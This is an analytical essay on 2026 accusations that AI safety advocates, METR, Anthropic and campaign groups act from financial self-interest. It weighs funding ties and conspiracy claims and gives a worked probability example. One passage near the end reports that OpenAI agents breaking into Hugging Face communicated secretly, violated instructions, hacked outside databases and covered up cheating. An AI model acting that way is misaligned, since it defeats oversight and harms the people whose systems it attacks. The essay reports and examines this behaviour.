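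Sacks made the test sound easier than it is. He wrote that the simplest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it", and in the same post he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". An agreement between two dominant companies to hold back their products could violate antitrust law, so their lawyers would want permission first. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival, so even a sincere executive has a reason to want a rule for everyone.

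Sacks also said that slowing down was good business, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits. He may be right, but this is a different accusation from regulatory capture, because a company that makes its product safer for fear of being sued is not taking anything from the public.

President Trump went further and posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". The White House shared a message from a Pentagon account saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) quotes both. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) made a nationalist objection, that effective altruism puts the "global good" ahead of particular people and communities. This roughly describes the movement's values, since effective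 altruists generally count a foreigner's life as equal to a compatriot's, and a nationalist is entitled to object. The Blaze also suggested that METR's connections could lead to fraud and corruption, but its only evidence was old friendships, a marriage and the number of METR staff who came from Oxford.

A few critics on the left, such as the commentator Jim Stewartson, dismissed the fears as industry hype, much as some critics of the 2023 open letters had done. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies using warnings of doom as marketing would not discourage their employees from talking about it, and that the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign before they could speak. That is a good defence of people like Coxon, but it works less well for chief executives, because a company might want its leader to give carefully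 worded warnings while everyone else keeps quiet.

### Who pays METR

Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". This charge deserves more attention than the others because people outside the AI companies cannot repeat most of METR's work and have to trust it. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR disclaimed the role Amodei proposed for it, saying that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude and that its work on them had consisted of informal pilots.

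According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), METR started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Most of its income comes from donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months. The supporters it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and several funds connected with effective altruism. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

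METR says it takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones, a costly rule now that Anthropic's staff are among the richest potential donors in the field. The companies do give METR access to their models and what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which AI companies normally charge). METR uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that withdrew them would make METR's work more expensive, but it would also attract a good deal of suspicion.

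The most widely read version of the charge came from the Substack writer Kevin Bass, who posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances on 14 September. It drew nearly five million views. Its plainest claim, that "the evaluator [METR] is on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass, 2026), is false. The argument Bass gave for it relied on a less direct financial link. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, had put his Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, which funds the organisations that support METR. Bass argued that if Anthropic failed, METR's funders would fail too, so METR cannot risk criticising Anthropic. He added that the same money funds Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, which he said spreads the alarm that makes METR seem necessary.

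Moskovitz acknowledged the shares but said they are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos, which did not check Bass's claims itself, reports that Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. That would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Bass wrote that the stock was worth "more than $7.7 billion", which treats Forbes's upper estimate as a minimum.

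He also said that this stock makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and that the network could not survive without it. Outsiders cannot confirm the first claim, because the foundation's latest available tax filing groups private investments into broad categories without naming Anthropic. The second claim is unlikely, since the same filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and hundreds of public stocks. If Anthropic collapsed, Good Ventures would have much less to give away but would still be one of the larger foundations in the United States.

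The link from Good Ventures to METR is the weakest part of Bass's argument. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears among the supporters METR names. Moskovitz's money could still reach METR, since the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds that could pass it on. But Bass had not shown that METR depended on that money, and the rest of the argument relied on this.

### Anthropic's shareholders and METR's staff

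Sacks's vaguer wording is better supported, because other METR supporters have connections to Anthropic's owners. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR also thanks "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024 when the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its stake. METR's ban on donations from AI companies' employees does not cover outside investors like these.

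The concern does not depend on any donor having asked METR for anything. An accounting firm may not own shares in a company it audits, even if all its accountants are honest, because owning them would make it harder to report bad news, and readers could not tell whether it had affected the audit. The conflict is less direct when a donor owns the shares instead of the auditor. METR's staff do not get richer when Anthropic's share price rises, but some of their donors do, or have more to give away.

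The personal connections are closer. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Christiano, who once shared a home with Amodei, is married to Ajeya Cotra. Cotra moved to METR from Coefficient Giving and helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president and now works for Anthropic.

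Some ties to AI companies are hard to avoid in evaluation work. Barnes, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR has to assess increasingly complicated safety arguments and therefore hires people who might otherwise work at the companies. This means that METR's staff can usually get a well-paid job at a company they are evaluating. Someone who had never worked near a leading AI developer would have no past ties to disclose, but would probably miss more.

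*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a 19-page set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The checklist in AEF-1 includes a question about whether any evaluator "simultaneously" works for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company in autumn 2026. The answer on the checklist was still "No", which was accurate because the evaluator did not work for Anthropic at the time.

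METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. He also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. The checklist for that report did not mention his old job. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, which would have included Cunningham's old job at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that no rule of this kind can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. His criticism is more useful than Bass's because it identifies rules that METR and others could change and does not depend on anyone being corrupt.

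On 5 November, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, METR published its assessment and said that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Companies do not usually welcome such criticism from an evaluator before a flotation. METR's conduct is also evidence against the view of Bass's followers, who would expect it to go easy on Anthropic, especially at that time.

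A determined critic could answer that the finding was good for sales, since METR was also telling investors that Anthropic's AI had sped up its own research.

People could read almost any finding about AI progress as advertising. But the remark about the risk report concerned Anthropic's candour and had no obvious promotional value.

Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" but accepted that the redactions made its work harder for others to check. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on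 METR's word.

Under a separate arrangement that began in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and details of model design. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further checks.

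### The 18 minutes

Sacks's word "psyop" implied that someone had planned the public alarm. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, set out to show who. The Stanford Review alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown, using the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. Its evidence was of several kinds:

- Shared funders. The advocacy group Encode, which gave the employees' letter organisational support, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Both also fund Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR.
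- Past jobs and personal relationships. Page Hedley of Guidelight AI Standards, the other group that supported the letter, used to work at Longview Philanthropy, a funder connected with effective altruism. The newspaper also mentions whom one researcher used to date.
- Accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Barnes and others opened as long ago as 2014.
- Timing. Members of Congress introduced two AI bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face gave their account of the attack. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon's own account was less than a week old and had no followers.

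Many of these facts are right, but several are wrong or mean less than the newspaper implies. It says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's president is Max Tegmark. It mentions Hedley's job at Longview alongside a $17.9 million gift from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund, but Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, after the fund had closed in FTX's 2022 collapse. It connects Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, to Anthropic because he donated to a super PAC that Public First Action funds, although Anthropic had barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections. It also claims a tie between Adler and the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress and is therefore an unlikely base for a campaign to slow it down.

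The newspaper also notes that both sponsors of the July bills, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, count Anthropic among their top contributors. Federal law forbids companies to give directly to candidates, so money listed under Anthropic's name must have come from its employees or its political action committee. Obernolte was also working on AI legislation before the attack. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 269-page draft that he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released in June. It would have required outside audits of the leading developers but also blocked many state laws on AI development for three years, which divided the safety advocates he was supposedly helping. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Obernolte and Trahan also introduced the July bill together. Legislators often put forward proposals they have already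 drafted when an event draws attention to the subject.

Shared funders and forum accounts would be weak evidence of a plot even if every detail were correct. Evidence supports a theory only if it would be less likely to appear if the theory were false. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn pay for so much AI safety work that almost any two organisations in the field share a donor, and many researchers have known one another since they were students. If 95 in 100 pairs of safety researchers have such a link whether or not they are plotting, finding another link is no evidence of a plot. The same method would connect The Stanford Review to Sacks, who edited it as a student.

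The timing is better evidence, because it concerns what people did that week, and it does show planning. A newspaper needs time to check and edit an exclusive interview, and commonly agrees not to publish it before a set hour. Coxon must have been talking to the Journal before 8 September, and he probably opened an X account to announce his resignation. People leaving a job with a public warning often prepare in this way. The timing implicates only Coxon and the newspaper in the planning.

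It is harder to explain how the first advocates found a thread by someone with no followers. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) names them as Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The Journal's article had been online for 18 minutes when Coxon posted, so they had up to 33 minutes to read it and look for him. It is also quite possible that someone told them in advance. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI with a warning of his own in 2024, and Coxon had worked there for years. Telling some like-minded people to watch for a post would be modest coordination, far short of a network staging a crisis.

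Fox News's Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and Coxon answered, "Not at all." That answer would be false if an advocacy group had arranged the interview, but nobody seems to have published a message or invoice showing that one did.

Townhall also asked what Coxon stood to gain. In 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, which shows that he had taken Moskovitz's money and had cared about these risks for some time. The scholarship was small compared with an AI researcher's salary, and he received it four years before he resigned. Resigning brought him fame and perhaps a future in advocacy. But his critics also established that he had been at Anthropic for less than two months. Company shares usually take longer than that to vest, so he probably gave up a lot of money by leaving.

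His short stay is a better reason for caution than the scholarship, because it limits what he could have learned about Anthropic, though not what he knew about OpenAI. Townhall conceded that none of its findings necessarily disproved his claims.

The Stanford Review ends by suggesting that AI safety may be a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", but doesn't say what they are. It allows that the proposed measures might reduce the risk of extinction. Its account also requires the effective altruists to have influenced Altman and Elon Musk, who both endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Neither man is known for taking direction from charities, and Musk and OpenAI had been fighting each other in court that spring.

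### ControlAI and the two bills

In early September, legislators in Washington and London proposed bans on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, within days of each other. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill, which would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The Labour MP Alex Sobel brought forward the British one. The campaign group ControlAI had worked on both.

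Sayer Ji (2026), a natural-health publisher, presented ControlAI's work on legislation as a hidden foreign operation. He first wrote that the Sanders bill was "drafted in London" and that one group had "drafted two national bans". He corrected both statements on 9 November, citing TIME, which had reported that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one", and Wired, which had reported that the group's American division "provided input" on the Sanders bill. He also withdrew a claim that Parliament's record did not disclose ControlAI's role, since Sobel had thanked the group in the House of Commons. The article still describes ControlAI as "now drafting national legislation in two countries".

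ControlAI wrote the British bill and told reporters so. Backbench MPs have little help with drafting, and campaigners have written bills for them before, although Wired called ControlAI's move unprecedented. Friends of the Earth, for example, drafted the Climate Change Bill that MPs introduced in 2005. ControlAI also gave Sanders "input" on a bill, as lobbyists of every kind do in Washington.

Ji's argument about disclosure is stronger, because a group that writes legislation should expect people to ask who pays for it. Neither sponsor's press materials named ControlAI, whereas anyone could look up which organisations had sponsored SB 1047 when California considered it. ControlAI's website does not name its funders, and its British accounts are too brief to show its income. Its American arm, a 501(c)(4), need not name its donors. Tallinn is the only funder reporters have identified, and they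 have not said how much he gives.

Ji links Tallinn to Anthropic, where Tallinn is an investor. The American bill would cover any system that someone could "easily" modify to give it the banned abilities. Outsiders can modify a model if its developer publishes it for download, but not Anthropic's models, which stay on the company's servers. Ji concludes that the bill would exempt Anthropic and reward Tallinn.

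He has found a real difference between open and closed models, and developers of open ones have reason to dislike that clause. But the bill would also forbid Anthropic to build superintelligence, and Anthropic is among the few developers close enough to the frontier for this to matter soon. A ban would probably reduce the value of Tallinn's shares, yet he publicly called for one in October 2025, when he signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute.

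ControlAI would also be an odd front for Anthropic. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, complained as early as 2023 that effective altruists had become subservient to the AI companies. The simplest reading is that Tallinn invested in a company he hoped would be careful and also funds people who want to stop its work. That is arguably inconsistent, but it is hard to see how he profits from funding them.

### Ten thousand tweets

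Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project in turn investigated who was attacking the safety advocates. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the idea that AI safety was a paid influence campaign. He then sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.

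All nine were old, but Johnston found that each rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Much of the posting came from people connected with the White House, a16z, Leading the Future and two other political groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, was also part of this network. But Johnston found that commentators with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, also posted heavily. He concluded that the accusation of running a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

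His data cannot support a conclusion about the backlash as a whole. He chose accounts that were already promoting the narrative, so he could describe the loudest critics but could not estimate what share of all criticism came from the industry. His sample would have missed thousands of unconnected people with a few dozen followers each. The sudden rise is also unsurprising, since a thread with more than 170 million views would make both sides post more. To learn whether the critics were unusually coordinated, he would have needed to analyze safety advocates' accounts in the same way.

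Johnston's inference has the same weakness as The Stanford Review's. Both observe that people who know each other and share funders spoke up in the same weeks, and suggest that they planned it. But investors in AI companies who all dislike regulation will post similar things without instructions. Johnston's case is stronger in one respect, because Leading the Future's nonprofit, which is part of this network, had already paid influencers for posts that did not name it. That makes it more reasonable to ask whether anyone paid for the tweets, but it does not show that anyone did.

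He has an interest of his own, because OpenAI subpoenaed his group in 2025 and OpenAI's president is one of the main donors to Leading the Future. Readers should allow for this, as for the job talks at METR, and then examine the method, whose problems would be just as serious if a neutral academic had used it.

Johnston thought that in many ways the attacks were working, and pointed out that the White House had adopted them. Mowshowitz, who is on the same side, thought they were bringing "diminishing returns". He quoted polling by David Shor in which 64 per cent of American voters said it was at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In the same polling, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. Neither figure measures the effect of the attacks alone, because voters had also been hearing about the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

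## What the cases share, and when an interest counts against a claim

In each of the disputes from 2023 to 2026, the accusers could show that someone on the safety side had money, a job or a friendship at stake, but they found it much harder to show that this had led to the warning.

| Case | Accuser | Accused | Alleged gain | Evidence offered | What was confirmed | Accuser's own stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
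| Open letters, 2023 | Marc Andreessen, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun | Heads of AI companies; nonprofits behind the letters | Rules that shut out competitors | Who signed; Sam Altman's call for licences | Altman did propose licences, but OpenAI also lobbied for lighter rules | AI investments, a start-up and Meta's open models, respectively |
| Advisers, 2023–24 | Critics in Politico; Senator Ted Cruz | Open Philanthropy, Horizon, RAND, GovAI | Influence; rules that favour OpenAI and Anthropic | Grants, job placements, a recording of a RAND meeting | The funding and RAND's help with the executive order; no benefit to a company | Cruz opposed the policies; the critics' stakes varied |
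| SB 1047, 2024 | Pirate Wires | Dan Hendrycks | Sales for his company, Gray Swan | His shares and the company's products | A conflict of interest until he gave up the shares; no effect on the bill | Its founder also worked for a venture capital firm |
| Autumn 2025 (White House) | David Sacks | Anthropic, then the whole movement | Regulatory capture | Support for SB 53; $1 billion from four donors | The support and the concentration of donors; little effect on general distrust of AI | Hundreds of technology investments |
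| Autumn 2025 (subpoenas) | OpenAI | Seven nonprofits | Money from Elon Musk | Agreement with Musk about OpenAI's restructuring | Musk's earlier gift to the Future of Life Institute; nothing on the others | It was fighting Musk in court and wanted to restructure |
| Elections, 2026 | Bull Moose Project | Effective altruist donors, Anthropic's founders | Political power for the left | A total of $43 billion | Large gifts to Democrats; most of the total is pledges | Unknown, since it does not name its donors |
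| Slowdown, 2026 | Sacks, Kevin Bass, The Stanford Review | Anthropic, METR, Jacob Coxon | Regulatory capture; money and influence | Shareholdings, friendships, timing | Ties between METR's donors and Anthropic's owners; no payment to METR and no staged resignation | Sacks was a technology investor; none known for the others |

The accusers' correct claims were nearly always about relationships, such as who had paid whom or who used to work where. Hendrycks is the only nonprofit leader they found to have a personal financial stake in a law he was promoting. Several accusers had larger stakes than the people they accused, though having a stake doesn't make either group wrong.

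### Companies and nonprofits

The charge is easier to make against a company, which has an obvious commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, though it is hard to show that the company asked for a rule that would hurt its competitors. With a nonprofit, the accuser must first identify a gain. Cruz and Bass did this by arguing that the nonprofits served AI companies, and the strength of their arguments depended on the links they could find.

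The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* avoids this problem by separating the two groups. It describes the effective altruists as true believers and the companies as sellers of a "commercially useful version" of the same fear, and it grants that most people in both camps are sincere. The alleged gain is then control over AI, a charge that critics of any regulation can make without examining anyone's finances. The charge fits the campaigners badly because, by The Dossier's own account, the most committed of them want to halt AI development entirely and would accept their friends being in charge only if a halt were impossible. People who mainly wanted control of a technology would not start by asking everyone, including their friends, to stop building it.

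Jeffrey Berry's test gives a clearer division. A group passes if its success would not selectively and materially benefit its own members or activists. The AI companies fail, and so does the super PAC network Leading the Future, whose main donors own or run AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's political arm came close to failing while Hendrycks held his shares. Public First's network is mixed, since Anthropic is its largest named donor but some of its other donors have nothing obvious to gain. PauseAI, Encode and Horizon pass, based on what is known about them.

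METR passes for now because it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations. It could fail later if a law required outside evaluations and METR began charging for them.

### How common the accusation is

Nobody seems to have measured how often critics accuse AI safety advocates of self-interest. Two surveys of the sceptics' arguments record such attacks without counting them. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected several dozen insults, including "fearmongers", "crypto-religious" and "technophobic". Most call the researchers foolish or hysterical. A few suggest a motive, such as "opportunism" and "mendacious FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt, an old name for a sales tactic). He also sorted the sceptics' objections under about 35 headings, none of which concerns the researchers' money.

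Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue in a footnote to *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, that AI safety research can't be a significant "scheme" to collect money. Their reason is that humanity would be better off if the problem turned out to be easy and all the researchers lost their jobs. Humanity would be, but someone running a scheme would be thinking about keeping their own job.

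Both surveys set out to rebut the sceptics, and their authors chose the examples, so readers cannot estimate from them what share of criticism alleges self-interest. The ten thousand tweets Johnston collected have the same limitation, because he looked for accounts that were making the charge. A proper count would need a random sample of sources such as opinion articles and legislative testimony about AI risk, with several readers marking which ones alleged self-interest.

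There are only impressions to go on. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who are sceptical of predictions of doom complain that "psychodramas and corporate conspiracies" have overshadowed careful study of the risk. They may be right, but they were writing during an unusually loud argument, which may have affected their view.

Safety researchers also accuse others of self-interest. Yampolskiy compared AI developers to tobacco and oil companies, and called their conflict of interest in judging their own products "unquestionable". Two years later, he and Ambartsoumean promised in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of sceptics, but then wrote that they could not in good faith say whether any sceptic had an ulterior motive.

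### The argument from interest

Some accusers only want to expose a conflict of interest, and many of them have done so. Others go on to draw a conclusion about AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. The group gains if people believe its warning.
2. The gain explains why the group gives the warning.
3. So the warning is no evidence that the danger is real.
4. So people may disregard the danger.

The claim that companies gain is often plausible. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* supports it with the example of the 1906 federal meat inspection law, which Congress passed quickly after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants. The largest packers had favoured federal inspection since 1891, because it got American meat back into European markets. They fought mainly over who would pay for it. The Treasury went on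 paying for the inspectors, and the packers' smaller competitors had to meet the same rules.

As with Weyerhaeuser and the spotted owl, the packers' profit is weak evidence about the danger. Sinclair, not the packers, wrote *The Jungle*, and he wanted readers to care about the workers. President Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago, and they confirmed much of what Sinclair had described.

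Unlike the packers, Anthropic both gives the warning and could profit from the law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes this argument in response to an essay that Amodei, the company's chief executive, published on 30 November. Amodei proposed that developers of frontier models be required to have them tested by government agencies or government-licensed outside organisations. The government could then block a release, or even training. Hot Air objects that Anthropic's founders, investors and friends would control all these institutions.

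METR has ties to Anthropic's owners, but under this proposal the government would decide whom to license. President Trump's White House had just spent the autumn attacking effective altruism, so it might well license someone else. Anthropic would also still have to submit its own models. Whether Anthropic would benefit overall depends on details that Congress has not written.

### Whether the gain explains the warning

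An advocate's gain explains a warning only if the advocate would probably not have given the warning without it. Hot Air starts from the principle that even the kindest people are self-interested at some level. If that is true, the principle also applies to Hot Air and to the investors who oppose regulation, so it cannot help anyone decide whom to believe.

Companies do use public alarm. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's thread, OpenAI published an essay by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calling for mandatory national safety rules. In the title, Lehane said that the "AI policy window" was open, and Malone News quotes his closing line: "We intend to use it." The essay is good evidence that OpenAI saw an opportunity in the public's fear, but not that OpenAI created it. The immediate cause of the fear was a researcher who had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's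 lives.

Other critics ask the opposite question. Erickson's *The Resurgent Doomers*, a podcast episode that features Sacks and Vice-President JD Vance, challenges Amodei on why anyone who believes AI could end humanity would run an AI company. The usual answer is that someone will build it anyway, so careful people should be at the front. Amodei may believe that, but he also stands to profit greatly from it. He wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A delay costs money, so it counts somewhat in favour of his sincerity, though outsiders have only the company's word for its length and the reason.

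Researchers inside the companies face the same question. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about the risks. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her, because the laboratory pays her. She is right, and arithmetic can help them decide how suspicious to be.

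### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and then an expert, who would give a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, warns her about it. How far the warning should change her mind depends on how often the expert would give it if there were no danger.

Suppose a disinterested expert wrongly warns about 10 per cent of safe technologies. Out of 100 technologies like this one, 20 are dangerous, and the expert warns about 18 of them. The expert also warns about 8 of the 80 safe ones. Since 18 of the 26 warnings are correct, a reader who hears one should put the chance of danger at about 69 per cent.

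Now say that the expert has something to gain from alarm, and gives a false warning 60 per cent of the time. There are still 18 correct warnings, but 48 false ones. Since 18 out of 66 is about 27 per cent, the warning has barely moved her. In general, if f is the rate of false warnings,

probability of danger after a warning = (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + f × 0.8).

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates for AI. In this example, a warning would be no evidence at all only if f reached 90 per cent, so that the expert warned just as often about safe technologies as about dangerous ones. The probability would then stay at 20 per cent. An interest weakens the evidence, possibly a great deal, but does not make the claim false.

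To show that an organisation's warnings are worthless, a critic has to show that it would issue them whatever the facts were. One test is whether it ever publishes findings that make AI look less impressive. METR did so in July 2025, when it reported that experienced programmers in a trial took 19 per cent longer with AI tools than without them. An organisation that issued warnings regardless of the facts would probably not have published that result.

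The same arithmetic gives more weight to warnings from people who lose by speaking. An employee with valuable shares might speak out half the time if the danger were real, but only 2 per cent of the time if it were not. His warning should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 20 to 86 per cent. Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares are likely to have vested, is closer to this employee than to the expert who profits from alarm. So is Robert O'Callahan, who worked on faster AI chips at Google. The blog thezvi reports that he resigned soon afterwards because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Both may have gained something else, such as attention, so 86 per cent would be too high in their cases.

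### What remains when the witness is discredited

If a critic shows that a group's warnings are worthless as evidence, the reader's estimate of the risk returns to the 20 per cent it was before the warnings, not to zero. Few people would board an aircraft with a 20 per cent chance of a dangerous fault, even if the mechanic who reported it was paid by the hour and so gained from finding more work.

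There may also be evidence that does not depend on the group. The Breakthrough Journal writers saw little sign that OpenAI's agents had acted of their own volition when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But they concluded that there was reason for concern, because the agents had communicated secretly, violated instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating. They based this conclusion on what the software had done, not on the finances of the people who investigated it.

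A claimant's interests matter more when nobody else can check the claim. For example, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November report on the company. METR sees such evidence only because Anthropic allows it, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with the strict independence of bank examiners. METR's ties to Anthropic's owners would matter much less if Anthropic published the data. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needed far more and better concrete evidence.

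### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

On 15 October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander responded on Astral Codex Ten to the familiar charges that AI companies' warnings are marketing, a distraction from present harms or a bid for regulatory capture. He called all three "clearly false". In his view, experts with no tie to the companies are just as worried as those inside them, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

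His evidence about the leaders' earlier warnings is the best part of the argument. In October 2013, when OpenAI did not exist and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he worried about how to get competing AI developers to cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon" and later gave $10 million for safety research.

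These men cannot have invented the danger to promote companies they had not yet founded. (Musk did have some financial interest in 2014, because he had invested in DeepMind.) The record is less useful for judging what they want now. Someone can sincerely hold a belief for ten years and still prefer the response to it that suits his business. Altman's 2015 post already contained a hint of this. He hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and founders generally think of themselves as good guys.

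Some evidence also supports Alexander's view that the plot would be foolish. By the autumn of 2026, legislators were proposing prison sentences for building superintelligence, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Companies trying to sell AI would have wanted neither. But Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion after years of warnings, so the warnings can't have deterred investors much. Companies can profit from an alarm without having planned it.

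Alexander is less careful about the independent experts. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years before he left in 2023. He also lists Paul Christiano among the people who left OpenAI and then warned about AI, though by November, according to Mother Jones, Christiano was on OpenAI's board. Alexander remarks in passing that LeCun, the one founder of deep learning who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That is true, but he objects when other people make the same kind of hint about Amodei.

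### The AI Impacts survey

A survey is better evidence than a list of names, because nobody picked the respondents for their opinions. Alexander relies on one by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

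The survey's respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was about 18 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. Seventy-two per cent of respondents wanted more AI safety research.

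The researchers disagreed widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the chance at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that "the field can’t agree on anything". (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored his post, though the figures are not his.) Thirty-four per cent of the researchers wanted AI to advance faster over the next five years, 34 per cent wanted it to advance more slowly, and 29 per cent preferred the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the events of 2026, but different questions or a different sample could also explain the gap.

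The researchers worried more about other risks than about extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A person can worry mostly about deepfakes and still see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the two results are compatible.

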